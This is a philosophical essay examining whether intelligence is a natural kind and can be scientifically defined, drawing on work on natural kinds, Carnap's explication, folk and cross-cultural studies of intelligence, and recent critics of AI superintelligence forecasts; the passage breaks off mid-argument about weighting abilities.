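# Can intelligence be defined if it is not a natural kind? The folk-concept objection and the replies to it

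## Natural kinds, folk concepts and kinds of definition

In the philosophy of science, a natural kind is a group whose members share something that explains their common behaviour and supports inferences about new members. Gold is a natural kind, but the collection of all things that weigh one kilogram is not. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether intelligence is one. The disagreement now matters in practice because companies, governments and forecasters describe AI systems as more or less intelligent than one another and than people. Some philosophers and AI critics hold that "intelligence" is an everyday word that doesn't correspond to any real division in nature, so nobody can define it scientifically and calling a machine "more intelligent" has no definite meaning. Defenders of the concept reply that a loose cluster of correlated abilities is enough, or that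 one can simply choose a meaning and reason from it.

A definition of intelligence might have to match a real division in nature, or we might be free to decide what the word means. Other fields accept both kinds of definition. *Definitions* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with examples that include a chemist who discovers the definition of gold and a mathematician who stipulates the definition of "group". The chemist can be wrong about what gold is, while the mathematician's definition can't be wrong, though it may turn out to be useless. Much of the argument about intelligence is about whether psychologists and AI researchers are in the chemist's position or the mathematician's.

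### Joints and inferences

The phrase "carving nature at its joints" goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus* (265e), where Socrates recommends dividing a subject along its natural joints and not hacking through the parts like a bad butcher. Carving at the joints means sorting things by divisions that exist in the world, and not only in our interests or habits of speech. Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds* (2023), illustrates the sceptic's retort with two diagrams of a cow, one marked with the American cuts of beef and one with the British. The lines run in different places, and a butcher would be wrong to think that his own were the only true ones.

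Nobody can directly compare a category with the divisions in nature, so the usual test is whether the category lets people infer things that they did not put into it. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman called such concepts *projectible*, meaning that people can reliably expect of other instances what they have learned from some of them. Khalidi puts this more exactly. A predicate P is projectible relative to a predicate Q if and only if there is a legitimate inductive inference from "x is P" to "x is Q". From "this is beryllium" one may infer "this melts at 1560 K", and the same inference holds for every other sample of beryllium. From "this has a mass of one kilogram", which Khalidi says of both his laptop and a pineapple, one can infer only trivialities, such as that the object has a mass of less than two kilograms.

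A concept can support inferences to some properties and not to others, so the question of whether intelligence is projectible is incomplete unless we specify which properties we want to infer. For example, "intelligent" might support an inference from a child's skill at arithmetic to their vocabulary, but not from a program's skill at chess to its ability to drive.

Goodman also showed that we cannot identify the projectible concepts from observations alone. His example is "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald seen so far supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds not examined before that date are green, and the second that they are blue. Khalidi suspects that the puzzle, taken as a question about ultimate reality, has no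 satisfactory answer. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) describes a more modest response that empiricists took from W. V. O. Quine, an induction about inductions in which we learn from experience which sorts of category work and keep using those. Boyd goes further and argues that judgements of projectibility always rest on background theories, which new data can overturn. If he is right, we cannot find out whether "intelligent" is projectible by reflecting on the word, and must instead investigate which abilities occur together.

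### What holds a kind together

Philosophers disagree about why some concepts project and others don't, and intelligence fares differently under each of their main accounts.

On the traditional account, members of a natural kind share an essence. John Locke distinguished the idea people attach to the word "gold", that of a yellow, heavy, malleable and fusible body, from the constitution of the metal's "insensible parts", on which those qualities depend. Chemists have since found that constitution. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons. Essentialists require properties that are necessary and sufficient for membership and that belong to the kind in every possible world where it exists. Stricter versions also require the properties to be internal and microscopic. Few categories outside physics and chemistry meet these requirements. As Khalidi reports, some philosophers of biology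 deny that any set of properties is common to all and only the members of the fruit fly species *Drosophila melanogaster*. Others point to descent from a certain lineage, but that is a relation to ancestors, not an inner structure. Intelligence would very probably fail the essentialist's test too, but that is a weak reason for singling it out, because most of what biologists and psychologists study also fails.

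Boyd designed his account for such cases. A *homeostatic property cluster* is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, not because they share a single essence. His main example is a biological species. Members of a sexually reproducing species tend to share features of anatomy, physiology and behaviour, though a given animal may lack several of them. Interbreeding keeps these features together by moving genes between populations. The boundaries of a species are vague, and Boyd thinks they should be, because new species arise through populations intermediate between the parent species and its offshoot. A sharp line would hide the variation on which evolution depends. A concept can therefore be scientifically sound even if it has borderline cases that no definition will settle.

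Critics have pressed on the mechanism. An electron has no inner workings that produce its mass, charge and spin, and yet it is as good a natural kind as any. Male and female recur across the animal kingdom while the mechanisms behind them vary: chromosomes control sex in humans, and temperature often does in reptiles. Khalidi therefore drops the demand for a mechanism and asks only that causal links of some form connect the properties, so that a kind is a recurring node in a causal network. Boyd conceded in his last paper on the subject that not all natural kinds are homeostatic clusters. The difference has consequences for intelligence. On a strict reading of Boyd, correlated abilities in people, crows and computer programs would need a common mechanism behind them; on Khalidi's view several quite different mechanisms might do. (Davide Serpico, a philosopher who has applied this debate to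 intelligence, doubts that anyone needs to treat it as a kind at all.)

Ingo Brigandt, a Canadian philosopher of biology, emphasizes the purposes for which people use a kind. In *Natural Kinds and Concepts*, he discusses money, which can consist of gold, paper or electronic records. These have no structure in common, but economists still state general truths about money, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. He considers it moot whether money is *really* a natural kind, and thinks it more useful to ask which inferences and explanations scientists want and how well the grouping serves them. Anyone who defines intelligence by what a mind can do treats it as a kind like money rather than one like gold, whose samples share a structure.

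Brigandt's later paper *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'* extends the point to practical and political aims. Biologists first distinguished the species of *Anopheles* mosquitoes, some of which carry malaria, using the biological species concept, which relies on interbreeding. This helped them understand how the disease spreads. More recently, some have argued that fighting malaria calls for the phylogenetic concept, which relies on lines of descent and yields finer distinctions. Khalidi objects to letting such aims influence classification, because interests other than the interest in knowledge can lead investigators away from real causal patterns. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Khalidi accepts that classification depends on interests, arguing that an interest in finding real groupings can succeed, and Brigandt accepts that the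 facts determine which grouping serves a given aim.

Boyd argues that a definition must follow the facts, rather than convention, to the extent that people use the concept for induction or explanation. The definition of "gene" should therefore contain little convention, while the definition of "fish fork" can be almost wholly arbitrary. "Legally married in New York State" is a mixture, since it involves both consent, a psychological notion used in explanation, and rules about who counts as properly ordained clergy. By this rule, the organisers of a competition may define "most intelligent program" however they like. But a forecaster who expects the winner to excel at untried tasks is making an induction, and needs a definition that supports that inference.

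### What science does with folk concepts

Intelligence began as a *folk concept*, one that ordinary people use without a theory and learn from examples rather than from a definition. Many scientific concepts began the same way, and their later histories differ.

Heat is a folk concept that science successfully made more precise. People sorted things into hot, warm and cold long before they had thermometers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* summarises Carnap's view that this case shows a typical progression from a classification ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") to a number ("25 degrees centigrade"). Measured temperatures agree with most of the old judgements and add distinctions too fine to feel by hand. They also correct some of those judgements, since a metal railing and a wooden one at the same temperature may feel quite different on a winter morning.

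Carvers and traders used the word "jade" for a hard, usually green ornamental stone, but nineteenth-century chemists found that the word covered two minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium with varying amounts of iron. The two look alike and take a similar polish, so "jade" remains useful to jewellers. A mineralogist who wants to infer a sample's composition needs to know which of the two minerals it is.

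Scientists kept fish as a single concept but changed what it covers. The everyday concept once included whales, and it works well enough for everyday purposes such as selling fish. Biologists needed a group they could generalize about widely, and too many of their generalizations would be false of whales, which breathe air and are warm-blooded. Carnap called the biologists' replacement *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", to distinguish it from the ordinary word.

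Scientists also discard some categories altogether, as psychiatrists did with hysteria. Nobody could have predicted from the ordinary use of "hot", "jade" and "fish" what scientists would do with each concept. So a concept's folk origin isn't evidence of whether scientists can use it.

### Five things a definition can do

People who argue over the definition of intelligence are often asking for different things under one name. At least five matter here.

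| What the definition does | Example | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports usage | A dictionary entry for "cool" | Speakers use the word differently |
| States what a thing is | Gold is the element with 79 protons | Investigation of the thing shows otherwise |
| Stipulates a meaning | A "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being | It is useless or misleading; it can't be false |
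| Explicates a concept | *Piscis* in place of everyday "fish" | It serves the purpose worse than a rival |
| Operationalises a concept | The harder mineral is the one that scratches the other | The procedure misses what people wanted to measure |

The term "raimex" is an example of stipulation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Once someone has stipulated its definition, "raimexes are rational" is certain, and no experiment could refute it. But the sentence gives no information about whether any raimexes exist, or what else they are like. Similarly, a researcher who stipulates a meaning for "intelligence" can be certain of what follows from the definition, but can't learn from it whether anything is intelligent in that sense, or what else such things have in common.

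Operationalists held that the meaning of a scientific term is the procedure used to measure it. Boyd argues that this view failed because scientists revise their procedures when their theories improve, which would make no sense if the procedure fixed the term's meaning. A procedure can still be a good way to measure a concept that someone has specified in another way. The categories in the table also overlap. For example, Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, counts the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs's scratch test for hardness, an operational definition, as an explication.

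### Carnap's criteria for an explication

Explication is the least familiar of the five and probably the most useful for intelligence. Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher and a leading member of the Vienna Circle, set out the method in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). One starts with a vague concept and clarifies informally which use of it is at issue, mostly by giving clear examples and clear non-examples. Then one introduces an exact concept to take its place for some theoretical purpose, with explicit rules for its use. Carnap judged the replacement by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

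- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter, though considerable differences are allowable.
- **Exactness.** The rules for the new concept are more precise than the old usage was.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept figures in many laws or generalisations.
- **Simplicity.** Among candidates that do well enough on the other counts, the one with simpler rules and simpler laws wins.

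The criteria can conflict. *Piscis* is less similar to the older concept of fish, because it excludes whales, but it is more fruitful. No explication is uniquely correct. Several exact concepts may replace the same vague one for different purposes, so two researchers with different exact concepts of intelligence need not be contradicting each other.

Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected that to replace an ordinary concept with an exact one is to "change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the looseness of ordinary language, and that a more exact language exposes the confusion. His work on confirmation gives this reply some support. Carnap distinguished two concepts that scientists may be using when they say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. E confirms H *absolutely* when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some fixed threshold.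 E confirms H *incrementally* when P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the prior probability of H. If the threshold is 50 per cent, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 5 to 30 per cent confirms it incrementally but not absolutely. Carl Hempel had shown that a handful of plausible assumptions about confirmation imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Some of those assumptions concern absolute confirmation and the rest concern incremental confirmation, so the absurd result no longer follows once the two are kept separate.

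Strawson's complaint has more force when people still want the original question answered after the concept has been replaced. If someone asks whether machines will become more intelligent than people and gets an answer about a newly defined quantity, she can fairly ask how that quantity relates to the abilities she had in mind. However exact the new definition is, answering her requires showing how similar it is to the original concept, and that requires some idea of what people ordinarily mean by "intelligent".

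## What people ordinarily mean by intelligence

Most people can say which of their acquaintances are intelligent, but few can define the word. The American psychologist Robert Sternberg goes further in *The Concept of Intelligence* (2012), saying that everyone has a folk theory of intelligence and nobody knows for certain what intelligence is. He has studied these folk theories since the late 1970s. He separates explicit theories, which psychologists build from data on how people perform tasks, from implicit theories, which people already hold and researchers can discover only by asking. A survey of implicit theories shows what people count as intelligent, but not whether the abilities they have in mind occur together.

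### Resemblance to a prototype

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things an ordinary word covers may share a *family resemblance* but no common element. In the 1970s the psychologists Rosch and Mervis, in *Family Resemblances*, examined whether such resemblances underlie the structure of categories that have prototypes. Prototypes are the typical or ideal examples with which people compare new cases. Most people, even without knowing any botany, think an orange is a better example of a fruit than an olive is.

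The cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser applied the idea of a prototype to intelligence in 1979. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, summarises Neisser's view as the claim that we regard people as intelligent to the extent that they resemble our prototype of an intelligent person. If that is right, intelligence is a matter of degree and requires no single ability. A taciturn engineer and a quick-witted barrister might both be close to the prototype without being much like each other. The concept will also have borderline cases, as Boyd's biological species do, but people can have a prototype even if no mechanism causes its features to occur together.

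Sternberg and three colleagues tried to find out what the prototype contains. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1981), which followed a technical report (Sternberg, 1980), describes their three experiments. In the first, the researchers approached people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains, and asked them to list behaviours characteristic of "intelligence", "academic intelligence", "everyday intelligence" or "unintelligence". In the second, experts and laypeople rated the listed behaviours, for example by how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person. The laypeople also rated their own intelligence and took an IQ test. In the third, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent they were.

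The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. The laypeople's ratings produced three factors. Practical problem-solving ability included reasoning logically and seeing every side of a problem. Verbal ability included speaking clearly and being good at conversation. Social competence included admitting one's mistakes, accepting other people as they are and taking an interest in the wider world. The experts' ratings gave similar factors, a likeness Sternberg calls surprising. Both groups' prototypes therefore included a good deal that no IQ test measures, some of it closer to good character than to cleverness.

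These factors describe the raters' beliefs. Two behaviours end up in the same factor when people who rate one as highly characteristic tend to rate the other highly too, whether or not the behaviours go together in real people. However, the survey also found that people whose self-descriptions were closer to the ideal tended to do better on the IQ test, and the report calls this relation quite strong. The prototype may pick out some of the same abilities as the test, or people who did well at school may describe themselves as closer to the ideal because they know they did well.

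Sternberg returned to the subject in 1985 with a larger study, which also covered creativity and wisdom. Professors of art, business, philosophy and physics rated behaviours on a nine-point scale for how characteristic they were of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person in their own field. Thirty adults from New Haven did the same for an ideal person in general. Agreement within each group was high. When Sternberg split each group in half and compared the halves' ratings for intelligence, the reliability ranged from 0.84 for the art professors to 0.94 for the philosophers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only about a third of the professors he wrote to replied, so they may not be typical. Each group also rated its own list of behaviours, so the ratings of, say, physicists and artists cannot be compared directly.

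The 1985 results count against the suspicion that "intelligent" is just a general term of praise. In every group except the philosophers, the ratings for intelligence and wisdom were closer to each other than either was to the ratings for creativity. The business professors tended to rate the behaviours they thought most characteristic of a creative person as less characteristic of a wise one. People who used the three words as interchangeable compliments wouldn't have produced this pattern.

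### What the experts say

Experts agree with laypeople, and with one another, about what intelligent people are like, but they have never agreed on a definition. In 1921 the editors of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers how they defined intelligence, and printed fourteen replies. Lewis Terman, who had adapted the first French intelligence test for American use, defined it as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". Rudolf Pintner defined it as the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations in life. A mathematician who is helpless in a foreign city is intelligent by Terman's definition but much less so by Pintner's.

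Sternberg and Detterman (1986), in *What Is Intelligence?*, repeated the exercise with about two dozen experts. Even the essays' titles reflect different approaches. Anne Anastasi wrote on intelligence as "a quality of behavior", while J. W. Berry offered a cross-cultural view. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, compared the two symposia and found that learning and adapting to the environment were prominent in both. The later experts added metacognition, people's understanding and control of their own thinking. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected about seventy definitions from psychologists, AI researchers and reference works. Many describe an individual that interacts with an environment, succeeds at its goals there and can adapt to new goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter built a mathematical formula on these common elements.

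The disagreement may not be serious, since people who share a prototype may still pick different features of it when asked for a one-sentence definition. Terman and Pintner could presumably have agreed about the intelligence of most people they knew. But agreement this general is easy to reach. Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*, observes that most theorists accept that intelligence is a capacity to solve problems comparatively successfully, but only if "capacity", "problems" and "successfully" are taken broadly. Theorists who interpret those words differently will disagree about who is intelligent.

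Laypeople may also agree with experts because they learned their idea of intelligence from them. Curry's *On IQ and other sciencey descriptions of minds* traces how this could have happened in the United States. Terman published his test in 1916, and the next year psychologists adapted it for the army, which used the results in choosing officers. The College Board turned the army test into the SAT for college admissions in 1926. By the time Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, was founded in 1946, much of the public considered it settled science that IQ and intelligence were the same thing. Parents and schools then cultivated the skills that the tests reward, so the tests changed people as well as the concept of intelligence. Anyone who answered a questionnaire at an American railway station around 1980 had grown up with all this, so their agreement with psychologists is weak evidence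 that the two groups had independently noticed the same thing.

(Confusion between the two uses of the word is an old complaint. Linn (1989), in *Intelligence*, remarks that intelligence is both a scientific concept and a folk concept, and that this often disrupts communication.)

### Other cultures, other prototypes

People who grew up away from intelligence tests offer a better check, and their conceptions of intelligence do differ. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Serpell studied estimates of intelligence in a rural community in eastern Zambia. According to Curry's account of the findings, the Chewa people consider obedience and cooperation central to intelligence, traits that help the community succeed as well as the individual. Elena Grigorenko and colleagues published a study in 2001 of implicit theories of intelligence in a Kenyan village. The Luo people there use four distinct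 terms, which Curry renders as intelligence based on knowledge, on respect, on practice and on initiative. Each term has its own corresponding idea of success.

Social responsibility is also prominent in older Chinese thought. According to Sternberg and Kaufman, the Confucian tradition associates intelligence with benevolence, doing what is right and a lifelong enthusiasm for learning. The Taoist tradition prizes humility, self-knowledge and freedom from conventional standards of judgement. The West differs in emphasis, since Americans also include social competence in their prototype of intelligence. Americans differ among themselves too. In a 1993 study of parents of schoolchildren, Lynn Okagaki and Sternberg found that white and Asian American parents, who emphasised achievement at school, tended to think of intelligence as analytical ability. Latino parents, who put more weight on success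 in dealing with people, tended to think of it as social competence.

Curry generalizes from these cases that what people count as intelligence varies with what they count as earned success. His main illustration is a study by Sternberg and Grigorenko in Usenge, Kenya, where more than 95 per cent of the children had parasitic illnesses and the children treated themselves and others with herbal medicines. The researchers tested how much the children knew about these remedies and how well they could apply them, and also gave them standard tests of abstract reasoning and of vocabulary in English, the language of their schooling. Skill with remedies did not correlate with the reasoning scores, and it correlated negatively with the vocabulary scores.

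Sternberg and Grigorenko explain this by what the villagers find useful. Many families in Usenge saw little value in Western schooling, and some people wouldn't take studious children as apprentices. Curry infers that in Usenge the smart children predictably skip school, and that a neighbour might explain a girl's constant reading by saying that she had always seemed a bit dull. The correlations alone don't support this inference. A simpler explanation also fits them, which is that children who spend their time on one kind of knowledge have less time for the other. The tests also measured what children know, not whom the villagers call clever. The inference therefore depends on Sternberg and Grigorenko's account of what the families valued, which is plausible but a different sort of evidence.

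A sceptic may also doubt the translation. If a Chewa word covers obedience, it may mean "good sense" or "being well brought up" rather than "intelligence". Curry replies that researchers have found notions of intelligence in every culture they have investigated, and that these notions share the core idea of being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems. But he also holds that a conception without this core wouldn't be a conception of intelligence, which makes his claim that the core is universal partly true by definition. Only the claim that every culture has *some* concept with that core could have been false.

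### Whose puzzles, and compared with whom

Curry builds his own account of the folk concept on this core. He argues that to call someone smart is to say that they are comparatively good at solving the intellectual problems, or "puzzles", that the speaker thinks worth solving. Roughly, a person is intelligent relative to an interpreter if and only if they are better than most of their peers at the puzzles that the interpreter considers worth solving.

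The word "better" makes the judgement comparative. Calling a woman smart places her above most of her peers, whereas calling her a skilled welder need not rank her against other welders. So if everyone in a town became twice as good at every puzzle, nobody there would become smarter relative to their neighbours. The standard also depends on who the peers are, so a bright six-year-old may not be able to do what a dull adult can.

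The judgement depends on the interpreter because people assess others against a stereotype, and they have more than one. The stereotypical book-smart person reads, writes and does arithmetic well, while the street-smart one can size up a situation and make money quickly. Some stereotypes are thin, covering little more than quick abstract reasoning, while thick ones include true beliefs and character traits. A villager in Usenge, for example, may not consider people intelligent unless they have true beliefs about herbal remedies and can apply them under stress.

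Curry takes from the English philosopher Gilbert Ryle the idea that intelligence is a disposition, or tendency, to think and act well, not a hidden mechanism that causes good thinking. People who call a colleague clever aren't speculating about her working memory. Sternberg defines intelligence as the ability to succeed in life by one's own standards, within one's own culture, but Curry objects that other people can also properly assess us by their own standards. A teacher from San José, California, and the uncle of a child in Usenge may judge the same child differently, and Curry holds that both are right, because she is intelligent relative to her uncle's stereotype and unintelligent relative to the teacher's.

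Claims that are relative in this way can still be factual. "Oslo is north of here" is true in Rome and false in Tromsø, as a matter of geography. On Curry's account, claims about a child's intelligence work in much the same way once we know the interpreter's stereotype and the people with whom the interpreter is comparing the child. The uncle would be wrong if his niece regularly confused the remedies and her friends didn't. Curry borrows the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "real patterns" for what such judgements pick out. The child's ability to solve certain problems exists whatever anyone thinks of it, but whether that ability counts as *intelligence* depends on the interpreter.

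The account is less convincing about arguments. If the teacher and the uncle met, they would surely take themselves to disagree, whereas on Curry's view each is making a true statement and neither contradicts the other. He accepts this consequence, saying that no single fact settles whether the child is intelligent. One could add on his behalf that they do disagree about something else, namely which problems a child ought to be good at. That is a dispute about values, and better tests of the child's abilities wouldn't end it. (The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts that attract such disputes "essentially contested".)

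### Real abilities behind the judgements

Even if what people call intelligence depends on what they value, they may still be detecting something real. An example that Curry uses against "culture-fair" IQ tests shows why. Americans and Lithuanians practise basketball free throws more than Norwegians do, so it would be absurd to hold a free-throw contest to decide which nation has the better athletes. But free-throw shooting is a real skill, and the contest measures it well. A society's values explain why people admire and practise a skill, but they don't determine how good any given person is at it.

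Differences between stereotypes don't rule out a common cause either. Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, might contribute to every kind of intelligence that any culture has recognised. Curry accepts this possibility and thinks his account would still hold, because working memory would explain the abilities without being what makes people call them intelligence. He also insists that people could tell who was smarter long before tests existed, though he relies mainly on the everyday usefulness of such judgements rather than on an experiment.

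The abilities that people group together in one prototype may not go together in practice. American laypeople put problem-solving and social competence under one heading. Yet Kretzschmar and colleagues (2022), whom Curry cites, found no correlation between measures of social intelligence and the general factor in IQ tests, the single dimension that summarises how scores on different mental tests correlate. The Usenge results pose a bigger problem. A child there who is good with remedies can be expected to treat a fever sensibly, but her English vocabulary is likely to be, if anything, worse than average. Each skill counts as intelligence to some people, so a stranger who hears only that a child is "smart" can't tell which one to expect.

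## The folk-concept objection, premise by premise

Some critics of AI forecasts think that calling a machine "smart" is as uninformative as calling a child in Usenge "smart". Their complaint became a public quarrel in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker (2026) declined but set out his objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He first answered Pinker's charge that people who predict disaster treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals through humans to machines. Pinker (2026) responded at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* A few days later, Robbins (2026) restated the objection as the question "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker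 Brawl*, which imitates the novelist's voice.

None of these writers sets the objection out in full. Put together from several critics, it has six steps:

1. A scientific definition must pick out a natural kind.
2. The word "intelligence" groups varied abilities together because of human interests and customs.
3. Nothing unified underlies the group, and there is no non-arbitrary way to weight the abilities into one quantity.
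4. So intelligence has no scientific definition.
5. Talk of levels of intelligence, of its growth or of superintelligence (roughly, a mind far better than any human at almost everything minds do) needs such a definition.
6. So such talk is empty or unfounded.

The argument depends less than one might expect on the claim about interests and customs, since heat also began as a folk concept. The claim only removes one reason to expect unity.

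The third step contains two separate claims, that the things grouped together have nothing in common underneath and that there is no natural way to weigh them against each other. Either could be true without the other. Haircuts and steel have nothing in common underneath, but economists add them into a country's output by using prices as weights, which is sensible for many purposes. With measles, one virus causes the fever, the cough and the rash, but doctors have no natural way to weigh a degree of fever against a number of spots.

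Few of the critics accept all six steps. Several offer a definition of intelligence, so they can't believe that it has none.

### Planets, engines and essences

Planetary science has a subject even though astronomers don't define planets by an essence. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a body in the solar system is a planet if it orbits the Sun, has enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto failed the last condition. The planets don't share a composition, since Mercury is rock and metal while Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, and astronomers settled the boundary of the category partly by convention.

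A defender of the first premise could answer that planets do have in common the way they come to dominate their orbits. Engines are harder to explain away. People group engines by what they want from them, and a steam turbine shares almost no parts with a diesel engine. But a law of thermodynamics applies to all heat engines. If an engine takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and gives off waste heat at a lower temperature T₂, it can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat it takes in into work. With temperatures of 500 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 40 per cent. The concept of a heat engine is about as projectible as any, because the law also covers engines that nobody has built yet.

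So if a natural kind must have a shared inner structure, the first premise is false. If Khalidi's causal networks or Brigandt's useful groupings are enough, the premise is more plausible but much weaker. It then means roughly that scientists who want to use a definition for induction need a group they can generalise about. To show that intelligence fails this weaker test, a critic has to show that we can learn little about one of the abilities we call intelligent from the others. Pointing out that intelligence has no essence isn't enough.

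### A word that also praises

Hardly anyone disputes that interests and customs shape what people call intelligent. The Chewa include obedience, and Americans include being good at conversation. One version of the objection, which comes from W. B. Gallie, draws a stronger conclusion from this fact. Gallie called some concepts in art, politics and morality "essentially contested", meaning that competent speakers dispute them endlessly without any of the speakers being confused. Applying such a word both describes and appraises something, so no amount of evidence about the thing will end the argument.

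Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed label for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. He finds that "intelligence" has several of the properties Gallie listed. It is a term of appraisal, it has many internal parts, people revise it when new cases turn up, and rivals know that others contest it and use that to their advantage. He leaves open whether it has all of them. The doubtful one is that the disputants must recognise a common exemplar. (Einstein comes close to being one for intelligence, since critics and defenders in this debate keep reaching for him.)

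Aguilera Briones concludes only that better evidence about what AI systems can do won't by itself settle whether they are AGI. He illustrates this with the claim that current systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance support the claim, but those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills or on a battery of psychological tests don't. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so this is an illustration rather than an experiment.

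But his illustration counts against the conclusion that intelligence has no scientific definition. Each rival definition is clear enough for a researcher to know what to measure, and Aguilera Briones himself says that they measure different quantities. So the problem with a contested concept is that it has too many definitions. Researchers can measure how much of each quantity a given system has, even while they disagree about which one to call intelligence.

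### One capacity or many

Adam Becker, a science writer, comes closest to accepting the whole argument. He reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, in "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying" (*The Atlantic*, September 2025). Stephen quotes the review at length in *AI Superalignment, Superintelligence Book*. Becker complains that the book treats intelligence as "a discrete, measurable concept" that grows with resources and processing power. He argues that a person may be brilliant in one area and hopeless in another. Einstein wasn't a great novelist, and the chess champion Bobby Fischer was a paranoid conspiracy theorist. Becker also points out that no human can naturally match a bat's ability to hunt by echolocation.

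The two men are weak evidence. Even if human abilities are quite strongly correlated, a great many of the world's billions of people will excel at one thing and be poor at another. Examples picked because they are striking don't show how common such people are. The bat is a better example because it belongs to another species and its skill depends on equipment that humans lack. It suggests that whatever makes abilities correlate among humans may not do so across species.

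Stephen replies that nobody who lacks an account of human intelligence should dismiss the risks from another kind. This is a fair answer to a critic who asserts that machines won't surpass us, but a poor one to a critic who argues only that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't made their case, as Becker does in much of his review.

Pinker had made a more careful version of the complaint three years earlier, in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog with a reply (Aaronson 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). In the essay, Pinker calls the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless. He exempts *g*, the general factor in test scores, which he compares to horsepower, a meaningful variable that doesn't explain how cars move. He finds most accounts of AGI either circular, because they use "smarter than humans" without defining "smarter", or mystical, because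 they describe a power to solve any problem.

Pinker then offers his own definition of intelligence as something like the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent, for example, may depend on whether the team wants to win or to lose on purpose, and on whether it plays under professional or college rules. Pinker infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will therefore produce better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

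That inference is too quick, because even if success is always success at something, people who succeed at one thing may still tend to succeed at others. Similarly, a car's fuel consumption always depends on the road and the load, but some cars use less fuel than others on nearly every road. Pinker's definition leaves open whether people's successes go together in this way. His comparison with horsepower also helps his opponents somewhat, since a haulage firm can compare engines, and plan around more powerful ones, without knowing how any of them work. The comparison is limited, though, because we can measure every engine's power in watts (one horsepower is about 746), but nobody has a unit for measuring both a translation and a chess game.

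Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has a different target, although his title, *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, in AI Prospects, sounds like the same objection. He does divide intelligence in two. We call children intelligent because of what they can learn and adults intelligent because of what they can do. An expert with a form of amnesia that prevents new learning can still have the second ability without the first. AI developers typically separate the two by training a system before deploying it. This division supports the claim that the word "intelligence" covers several capacities.

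But Drexler's main point is that intelligence is a resource, not an entity. He pictures many models that people copy, combine and update, with no single being that owns the intelligence. He writes of "superintelligent-level AI", so he clearly thinks that intelligence comes in levels. He objects to inferring from a very high level of intelligence that there is an artificial creature with a will of its own. Someone could agree with him about that and still think "intelligence" is a good scientific term.

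### Adding the abilities up

The fullest case against a single scale comes from two philosophers, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They oppose what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can stand, at least roughly, in one line from less to more intelligent. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" need this model, they point out, because a curve of exponential growth must have something on its vertical axis. (It needs more than an order, in fact. If one replaces every value on the axis with its logarithm, the order stays the same but the exponential curve becomes a straight line.)

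Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask the reader to imagine building the scale. One would divide thinking into types of task, weight each type, measure how well a system performs each, and combine the results, perhaps with a formula that penalises incompetence at anything important. Suppose the system scores 3.56 on this method, Model X. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

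Chilson and Schwitzgebel think using humans as the standard is also arbitrary, and ask why apes shouldn't be the standard instead. Humans learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, and a dolphin could complain about our performance in the sea much as we might complain about a self-driving car's performance in a chess tournament. It also isn't obvious that picking out objects in a cluttered room, which takes very complex visual processing, belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving vision out would exclude a large part of most people's thinking. Intelligence tests don't settle the matter, because at best their puzzles correlate with some wider ability "in one species".

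Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is nearly Pinker's definition. A system is more general if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments. They conclude that people shouldn't dismiss an AI system for one bizarre mistake or credit it with broad ability for a high IQ test score. These conclusions about how to study intelligence would make little sense if there were nothing to study.

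Their argument about weights is right as far as it goes, but the choice of weights doesn't always matter. Suppose that three systems take two tests:

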